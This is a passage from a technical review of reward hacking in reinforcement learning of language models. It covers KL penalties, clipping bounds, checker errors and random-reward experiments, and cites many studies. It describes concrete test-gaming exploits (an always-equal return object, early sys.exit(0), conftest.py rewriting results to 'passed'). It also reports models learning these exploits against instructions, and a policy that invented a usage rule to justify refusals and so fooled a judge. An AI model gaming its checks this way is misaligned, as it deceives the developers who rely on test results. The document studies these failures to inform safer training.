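But the accepted errors were mostly different bugs in what looked like honest attempts, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate gaming. An audit of 2,821 of these programs confirmed only 48 percent as wrong, partly because the stronger tests also had faults. The result may not extend to an exploit that a policy can repeat across tasks.

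Li and colleagues cite two more studies that support this view. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training tolerates checker noise of up to 20 percent according to Li and colleagues, or 15 percent according to Zhang. Rad and colleagues (2026) found that noise changes how fast a model learns but not what it ends up learning, provided the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Zhang objects that random noise is a poor model of a real loophole. Random errors average out over training, whereas a faulty test accepts the same wrong program every time.

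*Countdown-Code* provides the clearest evidence for amplification. Khalifa and colleagues seeded hacking through fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then greatly increased it. A rising hack rate alone would be compatible with the formula, since the table above shows it rising as β falls. But true success also fell in these runs. If training only filtered the reference model's responses, every rewarded response would gain probability in the same proportion, so honest success could only rise. Training must therefore have changed the ratio of hacks to honest successes among rewarded responses.

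The change carried over to tasks outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues used a language-model monitor to check for cheating in solutions to HumanEval, a set of Python problems, that passed the visible tests. The monitor flagged 3 percent of these solutions from Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles.

Li and colleagues also count three studies as evidence for amplification. Helff and colleagues compared finished models. Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic checker errors can delay learning, halt it at a plateau or make it collapse. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied how hacking in production environments generalized into broader misalignment. That result concerns what happens after a model has learned to hack, so it bears only indirectly on whether training changed the mix.

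### How shared parameters can suppress or amplify an exploit

Li and colleagues propose that both accounts can be right, depending on how many prompts the same exploit works on. They tested this in their multiplication environment, the 64 problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Their policy was a transformer with 101,706 parameters, about 1/15,000 the size of Zhang's main model.

The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The checkers at these two extremes made the same number of errors, so an audit that only counted errors would not distinguish them.

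The number of prompts that accept the same wrong answer matters because the prompts share parameters. An update that makes an answer more or less likely on one prompt tends to do the same on the others. In an example where the accepted wrong answer is 77, the policy writes it equally rarely on every prompt, and half of all its answers pass, the advantage of writing 77 is 1 − 0.5, or +0.5, on a prompt that accepts it and −0.5 on a prompt that rejects it (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). If all 64 prompts accept 77, they all push its probability up, but if only one does, the other 63 push it down.

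More generally, let u be the share of prompts that accept the wrong answer and V the average pass rate. The net push is proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A wrong answer therefore tends to spread when the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer that spreads early can later decline. If 80 percent of prompts accept the wrong answer 77, training tends to make 77 more common at a pass rate of 50 percent and less common at 90 percent.

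This formula is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues found that other interactions between prompts were about as large as the one it describes. The effect also depends on where the policy already writes the wrong answer. If the policy writes 77 almost exclusively on prompts where that answer is accepted, it seldom writes 77 on prompts where it is rejected, so training on those prompts can do little to discourage it.

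The experiments largely support the mechanism. Li and colleagues first used supervised training to give the policy an accuracy of 44 percent and an average hack share across prompts of about 0.128. They then ran GRPO with groups of eight and neither clipping nor a KL penalty. The average hack share fell by 0.103, almost to zero, when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose by 0.663 when all prompts accepted the same one. Training switched from suppressing hacks to amplifying them when about 27 percent of prompts shared a wrong answer.

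In a control experiment, each prompt had its own copy of the transformer, trained separately with exact gradients instead of sampled groups. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference. Even when all the prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the hack share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959. In that condition, the original transformer, trained in the same way but with shared parameters, had an accuracy of 0.840. This is good evidence that parameter sharing was responsible, at least in this environment.

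The size of the effect depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. These are the GRPO results:

| Learning rate | Change in hack share, own wrong answer on each prompt | Change in hack share, same wrong answer on all prompts | Final reward, same wrong answer on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
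| 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

The runs in the right-hand columns all earned nearly the maximum reward. At the lowest learning rate the policy hacked slightly less than it had at the start, and at the highest it hacked almost every time. (The changes of −0.103 and +0.663 come from choosing, for each run, the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best reward.)

Training may fail to suppress even narrowly accepted answers. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01, training increased the hack share by 0.210 when each prompt had its own wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 0.275. At every learning rate that did not make training diverge, hacking was higher when more prompts shared the wrong answer.

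### Adding the penalty back

A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's mix of answers, which can be better or worse than the mix that training would reach without the penalty. Li and colleagues tested this using exact gradients. When each prompt had its own wrong answer and there was no penalty, the hack share fell by 0.104 and accuracy reached 0.978. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the hack share did not change and accuracy reached only 0.821.

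The penalty had removed a helpful suppression of hacks. Most of the lost accuracy comes from preserving the mix of hacks and correct answers among those that pass the checker. Hacks make up about 0.128 of that mix on average, so even a policy whose every answer passed would have an accuracy of only about 0.872. The rest comes from answers the checker rejects, which still have some probability when β is 0.3.

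The more important case for preventing hacking is a penalty applied to an exploit that works everywhere. Li and colleagues also ran that sweep, but they show it only in charts, without reporting values. The test is weak anyway, because they used a learning rate of 0.001 with exact gradients. In their main runs with those settings, the shared wrong answer changed by an average of +0.028 without any penalty, well within the variation between seeds, so the penalty had hardly any amplification to prevent. The formula implies that a strong enough penalty would prevent amplification where it does occur, but this experiment does not establish that.

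Zhang's figures are pooled over tasks, but the flat pooled share is unlikely to hide changes on individual tasks. Across tasks, the share of wrongly accepted programs correlated with the share before training at 0.77 early in the runs and 0.76 late. A flat pooled share could hide such changes because filtering alone can shift it (by 0.057 in the multiplication environment).

Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang and Khalifa disagree because they studied different kinds of exploit. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were task-specific, whereas rewriting the checker works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*.

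This is still a hypothesis. Nobody has measured how widely these exploits are shared in the sense the theory requires, and Zhang found no change where the theory would suggest suppression. The multiplication environment is also very simple. Its responses are two tokens long, its policy learned the exploit in supervised training instead of discovering it, and any shared exploit is an identical string. Two programs written by a language model can tamper with tests in the same way but share little text.

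### Rewards without an upper limit

For learned reward models, whose scores have no fixed maximum, the theory allows a worse failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error and not from true quality, such a policy may be no better than the reference model.

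The proof uses a policy that makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose a score above t has probability 1/t² under the reference model. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average and requires a divergence of about 0.08. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.00015. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), each change would require a divergence of about 10.

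Pass/fail rewards rule this out because no response can score more than 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.00015 can raise the average of a reward between 0 and 1 by at most 0.009. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. It doesn't prevent ordinary hacking, because an exploit can still earn the maximum reward of 1.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if true quality has no upper limit, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. This result does not carry over to pass/fail checkers either. If a checker never rejects correct work, the error is 1 for an accepted wrong response and 0 for every correct one, so it depends on whether the response is correct, and the independence assumption fails. They acknowledge that this assumption probably fails for learned reward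 models too.

In experiments, they found little sign of heavy tails. Scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high under one of the models. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35. A more powerful search might find better sequences, but these models do not seem to allow the large reward gains at small divergence that the theorem describes.

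### Replacing KL with χ² divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that KL divergence penalizes rare behavior too weakly. They propose the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. In the earlier example, a policy that always uses the exploit makes it 1,000 times more likely, which gives a KL divergence of 6.9 and a χ² divergence of 999. A policy that always succeeds but keeps the original mix has values of 3.9 and 46.6. A KL penalty is therefore about 1.8 times as large for always hacking as for keeping the mix, while a χ² penalty is about 21 times as large.

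Their argument for χ² rests on a guarantee about true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between measured and true reward over the reference model's responses. Measure each policy's gains over the reference model in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in measured reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

In the example, ρ is about 0.975. For the policy that keeps the original mix, the formula guarantees that honest success rises by at least 76 percentage points, and the actual rise is 93. For the policy that always hacks, the formula allows a fall of 2 points, which matches the actual drop from 2 percent to zero. A developer who knew ρ could use the bound to tell a safe improvement from a possibly worthless one. But estimating ρ requires measuring the true reward on a sample of responses, and exploits may be too rare to appear in the sample.

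Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty does not change the hack share at the optimum. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that π(y)/π_ref(y) still depends only on the reward, so equally rewarded responses keep their original odds. Any advantage of χ² would come from how strongly it penalizes a policy that departs from those odds. This follows from the algebra, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it with pass/fail rewards.

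Their language-model experiment used a small learned reward model for training and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. Across five seeds, the median true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, each at its best coefficient. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference between the χ² and KL penalties was smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), although the χ² runs varied less.

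Laidlaw and colleagues expect a larger difference for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy whose individual doses stayed close to the reference policy's still drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small changes accumulated. They therefore recommend penalizing divergence in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its choice of actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a model that writes a single response to a prompt, but they can differ for one that runs commands and reacts to the results.

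## KL penalties in environments that can be gamed

When researchers varied the KL coefficient β in environments where a model could cheat its reward, a stronger penalty usually delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The recent experiments used a β of 0.1 or less. In theory, with a penalty that weak, the best policy may still hack almost every time on a task the model cannot solve honestly. A larger β might prevent more hacking, but it would also limit honest learning.

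### Learned reward models and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how policies exploit a learned reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 models to score well on a proxy, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout training.

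As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula fits the gold score well:

gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, and the initial policy has a score of 0. The formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to 0 at d = e^(a/b), which is e times the distance at the peak. A policy that keeps training has therefore lost all its gains once its divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

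Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but no better gold scores. The gap between the two scores, which indicates how far a policy is exploiting the proxy, was therefore larger with the penalty.

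The penalty made the gold score level off earlier. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, because a penalized run followed the same curve of gold score against divergence as an unpenalized one but ended at a lower divergence.

In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-chosen KL penalty prevented a large fall in true reward. If the penalty's coefficient, β, is too small, the policy goes past the point where true reward peaks, and if it is too large, the policy never gets there. But a developer has to measure true reward to find the best coefficient, and one who can do that could also avoid this fall by stopping an unpenalized run at its peak.

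Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

Later work with GRPO variants found a similar trade-off. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests several values of β on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model. Raising β kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration, which the paper attributes to the penalty treating all departures from the reference model alike, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. The best value of β may also change during a run, since Ackermann and colleagues got better results by lowering it in stages than by keeping it fixed.

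### A language-model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with current models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and scored responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores to serve as judges during training. Some of these judges reasoned in writing before scoring, and others gave the score directly.

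The researchers trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters as policies, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps with eight rollouts per prompt, and tested them on 1,000 new prompts. When the training judge gave the score directly and there was no KL penalty, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from that judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

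To test KL penalties, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge, was similar at every setting.

None of the penalties that Liu, Yu and colleagues tried prevented hacking, but it is unclear how the penalties affected the training reward. They write that the policies could reach high training rewards when β was larger than 0.01. They may have meant "smaller", because a weaker penalty interferes less with maximizing the reward, and their unpenalized policies had already reached the maximum. If so, penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 held down the training reward and still failed to protect the gold score. If they meant what they wrote, even a β of 0.1 was too weak to keep the policy from exploiting the judge.

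The gold judge can also be fooled. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, one policy learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high scores. So although a fall in the gold score is good evidence of hacking, a high gold score does not rule it out.

### Coding problems with planted exploits

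The most direct test on code comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026 by Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. They varied the KL penalty while trying to reproduce, with open models, the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other settings.

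The tasks were competition problems from a collection called CodeContests, in an environment that the researchers had made vulnerable to three exploits:

- The program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- It can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the run with a success code before the tests check anything.
- It can add a `conftest.py` file, which configures the testing tool, and use it to change the recorded result to "passed".

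The researchers removed easy problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than most of those they trained, solved only about 5 percent of the remainder. Honest successes were probably rare, so an exploit would have earned much more reward than most honest attempts. Passing the tests counted four times as much toward the reward as putting the reasoning in the required format.

They used DAPO to train the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b. In the main experiment, the system prompt described the exploits in detail and told the model not to use them. They trained each model at β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

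All four models learned to hack at most values of β. In a further sweep, Golechha and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model several styles of hint and also tested a β of 0.1. The model learned to hack sooner when β was lower, and most consistently when a low β was combined with a detailed description of the exploits in plain English.

Another experiment used a β of 0.02, in the middle of this range. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, changing only the end of the system prompt. The endings included a request to hack, an instruction not to hack, and a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six runs, earliest with the request to hack. A β of 0.02 was therefore not enough to prevent hacking for this model and these exploits.

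The evidence that a lower β makes hacking start earlier is weaker. The sweeps appear to have had only one run for each combination of settings, and Deng and colleagues found that the start of hacking varies a lot between identical runs. A difference between single runs at 0 and 0.005 could easily be due to chance. The overall trend is more credible because it also includes 0.1, but nobody has estimated how much a higher β delays hacking.

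The amount of hacking observed can also depend on when it is measured. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, training on an easier set of problems called APPS, learned to hack and then collapsed until its reward was close to zero. With further training it learned to hack again, more robustly than before. A researcher who stopped the run during the collapse would have found almost no successful hacking. Golechha and colleagues saw this pattern in several long runs and have no explanation for it. The system prompt still described the exploits after the collapse, which may have made them easy to rediscover.

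The written reasoning of models trained with a penalty mentioned the exploit less often, so a hack rate inferred from reasoning text can mislead.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory systems, many based on real rules with loopholes that governments or other institutions later closed. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the outcomes. Each time the model found a loophole, the program added a rule against it to the next prompt, so the model had to keep finding new ones. The researchers report that regularizing the training also slowed the search for loopholes in this environment but did not suppress it.

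### Hacking blamed on a missing penalty

In some reports of hacking, researchers blame the lack of a KL penalty without having tried one. In *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model made slide presentations by calling 14 tools to research a topic, plan the slides and build them. It was trained using GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0) and only two rollouts per prompt.

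After 200 training steps, the model finished 46 of 48 test presentations, with an average quality score of 0.724 out of 1. After 300 steps, it scored zero because it took two useful actions and then called a tool named `review_deck` on the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it called this tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The tool always reported success, which earned a reward of 0.01 per call, while more useful tools could fail and incur a penalty. The average training reward kept rising for most of the collapse, from about −0.6 just after step 200 to about −0.1 after step 400.

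Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name three causes: the lack of a KL penalty, the bonus for calls that achieve nothing, and the group size. They conclude that longer training needs a KL penalty (β above zero). This is plausible, since a policy that calls one tool on every turn is far from the reference model. But they did no training run with a penalty, so they cannot separate the three causes.

The other two causes could be enough on their own. With two rollouts per prompt, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, so a reward gap of 0.01 has as much influence on training as a gap of 2. A shorter run on three example presentations did not collapse, but it ended at step 200, before the collapse began in the longer run.

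### Why small penalties delay hacking

The KL penalty starts at zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. It grows only as the policy moves away from that model, so it barely discourages an exploit when training first reinforces it. Whether the penalty can stop the exploit later depends on its coefficient, β, and on how often the reference model already uses the exploit.

A simplified example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the model cannot solve a prompt honestly, and the reference model uses an exploit in 0.1 percent of its responses. At each step, the reward raises the exploit's odds in proportion to the difference between the average advantage of an exploit and that of a failure. The penalty lowers those odds in proportion to

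β · log(current odds of the exploit / its odds under the reference model)

At a hack rate of 1 percent, with groups of eight, the difference in average advantage is about 2.6. The odds of hacking are about ten times the reference model's, and the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. With β at 0.02, the penalty's effect is 0.02 × 2.3 = 0.046, which cancels less than 2 percent of the reward's effect. The table gives this percentage for other values of β and other hack rates.

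| β | Hack rate of 1% | Hack rate of 50% | Hack rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.02 | 1.8% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.9% | 37% | 39% |
| 1 | 89% | 372% | 391% |

The hack rate falls when the KL penalty is larger than the reward. A KL coefficient (β) of 0.02 hardly slows the exploit, and at 0.1 the exploit spreads considerably more slowly but still becomes dominant. With β at 1, the hack rate would settle at about 1.3 percent.

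This fits what Golechha and colleagues found and suggests their coefficients were too small to prevent hacking. But the example is simplified. The penalty applies to every token in a response, so it also resists changes in style and reasoning, which could slow training more than the table indicates. But their program skipped groups in which all the rewards were equal. If it also skipped the penalty for those groups, then while the exploit was rare, the penalty was weaker than the table indicates.

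The same arithmetic applies to scores from judges. Suppose the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1 point, and an exploit scores 4 points more than an honest response. With β at 0.1, the penalty balances the reward only when the odds of the exploit over the honest response are e^40 times what they were under the reference model. Almost any exploit the policy can find would become dominant long before that.

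A larger β would also limit learning of rare honest solutions. If an honest solution starts at 0.1 percent on a prompt with no exploit, a β of 1 would hold it to 1.3 percent, the same as the exploit. This is because the two have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model.

Even a large β does little to prevent hacking if the reference model already uses the exploit often. With β at 1, the hack rate in the example settles at about 40 percent if the reference model uses the exploit in 10 percent of responses instead of 0.1 percent. Describing an exploit in the prompt may raise its probability under the reference model, which receives the same prompt.

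Golechha and colleagues have some evidence that the prompt mattered. In a second set of runs, all with β at 0, they removed the description of the exploits from the prompt and changed settings to encourage exploration. The models instead learned about the exploits beforehand, by training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described them. With two runs per model, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers then combined the documents with the original prompt by mistake, all four models learned to hack.

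Removing the KL penalty was not enough to make the GPT-OSS models hack, but putting the exploits in the prompt was. This does not show how a penalty would have affected those runs, but it makes a missing penalty a poor general explanation for hacking.

The same KL coefficient, β, may also have different effects in different implementations. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that widely used training libraries compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly, so a run may not optimize the objective its developers intended. These libraries include TRL, which Golechha and colleagues used as the basis for their training code, and verl, which Liu, Yu and colleagues used. The error may not have affected their results. A sweep within one implementation still shows whether raising β reduces hacking there, but the values may not carry over to another.

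## Clip-higher, group size and dynamic sampling

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but, unlike a KL penalty, does not limit how far it can eventually move. Clip-higher loosens this limit for tokens that an update is making more likely. Developers often combine it with larger groups and dynamic sampling, and all three help a policy learn from rare successes. They should therefore help it learn rare exploits as much as rare correct solutions. There is little direct evidence for this, and most of the support comes from experiments with entropy and with randomly assigned rewards.

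### What each bound does

With separate lower and upper bounds, each token contributes

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A)

to the objective, where r is the probability ratio and A the advantage, as before. Standard GRPO uses the same ε, usually 0.2, for both bounds.

| Advantage | Ratio r | Contribution | Effect of a further update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to 1 + ε_high | r·A | Makes the token more likely |
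| Positive | Above 1 + ε_high | (1 + ε_high)·A | None |
| Negative | Down to 1 − ε_low | r·A | Makes the token less likely |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε_low | (1 − ε_low)·A | None |

The upper bound therefore affects only rollouts that scored above their group's average, and the lower bound only those that scored below it. Neither bound blocks updates that reverse a change in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has become less likely since sampling, the minimum is r·A, so the update still raises the token's probability.

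Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 if the sampling and training software agree on the probabilities. A run that makes only one update per batch therefore never reaches either bound, and changing ε_high has no effect. *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch, so its ratios could move away from 1.

A symmetric bound holds back rare tokens more than common ones. Suppose the updates on one batch would raise a token's odds by half. A token at 90 percent would rise to 93.1 percent, a ratio of 1.03. A token at 1 percent would rise to 1.49 percent, a ratio of 1.49, but with ε_high at 0.2 the objective stops increasing once the token reaches 1.2 percent. *DAPO* reports that the tokens that reached the upper bound in its runs had an average probability below 20 percent.

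The team raised ε_high to 0.28, which kept entropy higher. They left ε_low at 0.2 because they expected a looser lower bound to let training drive rare tokens to zero. They then measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, while adding their techniques to GRPO one after another:

| Training recipe for Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
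| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off for length | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + a graded penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over tokens instead of responses | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Each technique was added on top of the earlier ones, so its gain may depend on them. Clip-higher added 2 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Each score averages 32 attempts at the exam, but that doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The reward compared whole-number answers with known solutions, which left the model little to exploit, so the scores don't measure clip-higher's effect on hacking.

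Developers have since used looser bounds on tasks with less exact rewards. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) set ε_high to 0.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. For programming, the reward was the share of tests passed. The team found that the looser bound helped retain entropy, but considered a small KL penalty a stronger and more stable remedy.

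### How quickly a rare token can grow

In an idealized case, a useful token starts at 1 percent probability, and the updates in each batch raise that probability exactly to its upper bound. After n batches the probability is 0.01 × (1 + ε_high)^n, so it reaches 50 percent after about 22 batches with ε_high at 0.2, about 16 with 0.28 and about 12 with 0.4.

In practice, a token's probability can rise faster or slower than this schedule. It can rise faster because clipping only removes the token's own gradient once it has passed the bound. The update that crosses the bound can overshoot it, and updates on other tokens can keep raising the probability through the shared parameters. It can rise more slowly because the token may be missing from a batch or may never reach the bound.

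The arithmetic is the same for a token in a correct proof step and for the first token of a `sys.exit(0)` call that ends a program before its tests run. The objective contains only the ratio and the advantage, and both tokens have a positive advantage if their rollouts earned the reward.

Clipping also limits each token separately, so it slows an exploit more when the exploit depends on one very unlikely token than when it depends on several moderately unlikely ones. An exploit with a probability of 0.00001 might require a single token with that probability, or five tokens with a probability of 10 percent each. If every batch raised the probability of each required token as far as the upper bound allows, the single-token exploit would reach a probability of 50 percent after 60 batches at an ε_high of 0.2, or 44 at 0.28. The five-token exploit would take 12 batches at 0.2, or 9 at 0.28.

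But most of the delay for an exploit that rare would come from waiting for it to recur. The upper bound matters more once the exploit has reached about 0.1 percent and appears in most batches. A single-token exploit needs 35 batches to rise from there to 50 percent with ε_high at 0.2, and 26 with ε_high at 0.28.

The lower clipping bound could also affect hacking. On a hard prompt where one rollout cheats and seven honest attempts fail, the update makes the honest attempts less likely. If every batch lowers a token's probability by the full amount the bound allows, that probability falls from 50 percent to 1 percent in 18 batches with ε_low at 0.2, and in 38 with ε_low at 0.1. A tighter lower bound might therefore preserve honest approaches long enough for some of them to succeed.

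### Clipping and entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the two bounds separately. They split the change in entropy from one update into a part due to the reward, a part due to the lower bound and a part due to the upper bound. To remove the first part, they considered random rewards, where a token's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the token is. In one version of their analysis, the remaining change in entropy at a given position is proportional to

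p · (S_low − H) − q · (S_high − H)

where H is the entropy at that position. The surprise of a token is −log of its probability, and H is the average surprise of the tokens the policy would write there. S_low and S_high are the average surprise of the tokens that have passed the lower and upper bounds, and p and q are the chances of sampling such tokens.

If the tokens past each bound are more surprising than average, the lower bound raises entropy and the upper bound lowers it. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, so the average surprise, H, is 0.33. Only the rare token can pass an upper bound of 1.2 times its old probability, because the common token would have to exceed 100 percent. The rare token's surprise is about 2.3 before the update, far above H, and limiting its rise keeps the distribution concentrated on the common token. The lower bound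 also acts mostly on rare tokens, but it limits how far their probabilities fall.

The upper bound lowers entropy because trained language models give most of the probability to a few tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, a token whose probability had just risen by 20 percent would be less surprising than average, and the upper bound would raise entropy instead.

Park and colleagues also tested the result by training models on mathematics problems with checked answers, and with random rewards across a range of model families. They could control entropy and prevent its collapse by adjusting the clipping bounds. This also improved pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a gameable task, an attempt can succeed by cheating, so the same change could raise the chance of finding an exploit. Their experiments do not establish how often this would happen.

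### Training on random rewards

The claim that clipping strengthens a model's existing habits comes from experiments with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

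The model wrote Python code in its reasoning, without running it, in 65 percent of responses before training and more than 90 percent afterwards. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the change to a bias from clipping, which can amplify already common behavior even when the reward is uninformative. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by a co-author of the study in the newsletter Interconnects, describes a test without clipping. The results matched the team's expectation that clipping had raised scores by making code reasoning more common.

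However, the more frequent use of code can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain. Before training, responses with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and those without it 28.0 percent. If those two rates had stayed the same, raising the share of responses with code from 65 to 90 percent would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The rest of the gain must have come from higher accuracy in responses with code, responses without it, or both.

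In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation. They trained the same model on the same problems with random rewards, using a symmetric clipping bound of 0.2, groups of 16 and no KL penalty. They then repeated the runs with clipping turned off. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens.

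They also calculated that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because with random rewards the unclipped part varies randomly in direction and tends to cancel out over hundreds of updates. Even a small bias from clipping accumulates if it is always in the same direction.

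Clipping did change entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This agrees with the analysis by Park and colleagues that the upper bound lowers entropy, although turning off clipping removes both bounds. The result also indicates that the upper bound had the larger effect. One reason may be that a 20 percent increase is a smaller change in log probability (0.18) than a 20 percent decrease (0.22), so a token whose log probability moves equally far in either direction reaches the upper bound first.

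Clipping still served its original purpose of keeping training stable. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without it, accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but the gradients exploded around step 150 and performance fell sharply. They propose that random rewards are more likely to help stronger models because fewer of their randomly rewarded responses are wrong.

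Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw test problems before reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which models received the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that none of these accounts is complete. They trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. On responses written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The quality of the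 rewarded responses cannot explain the difference within each pair, because both checkpoints trained on the same ones. Memorized answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the test problems were synthetic.

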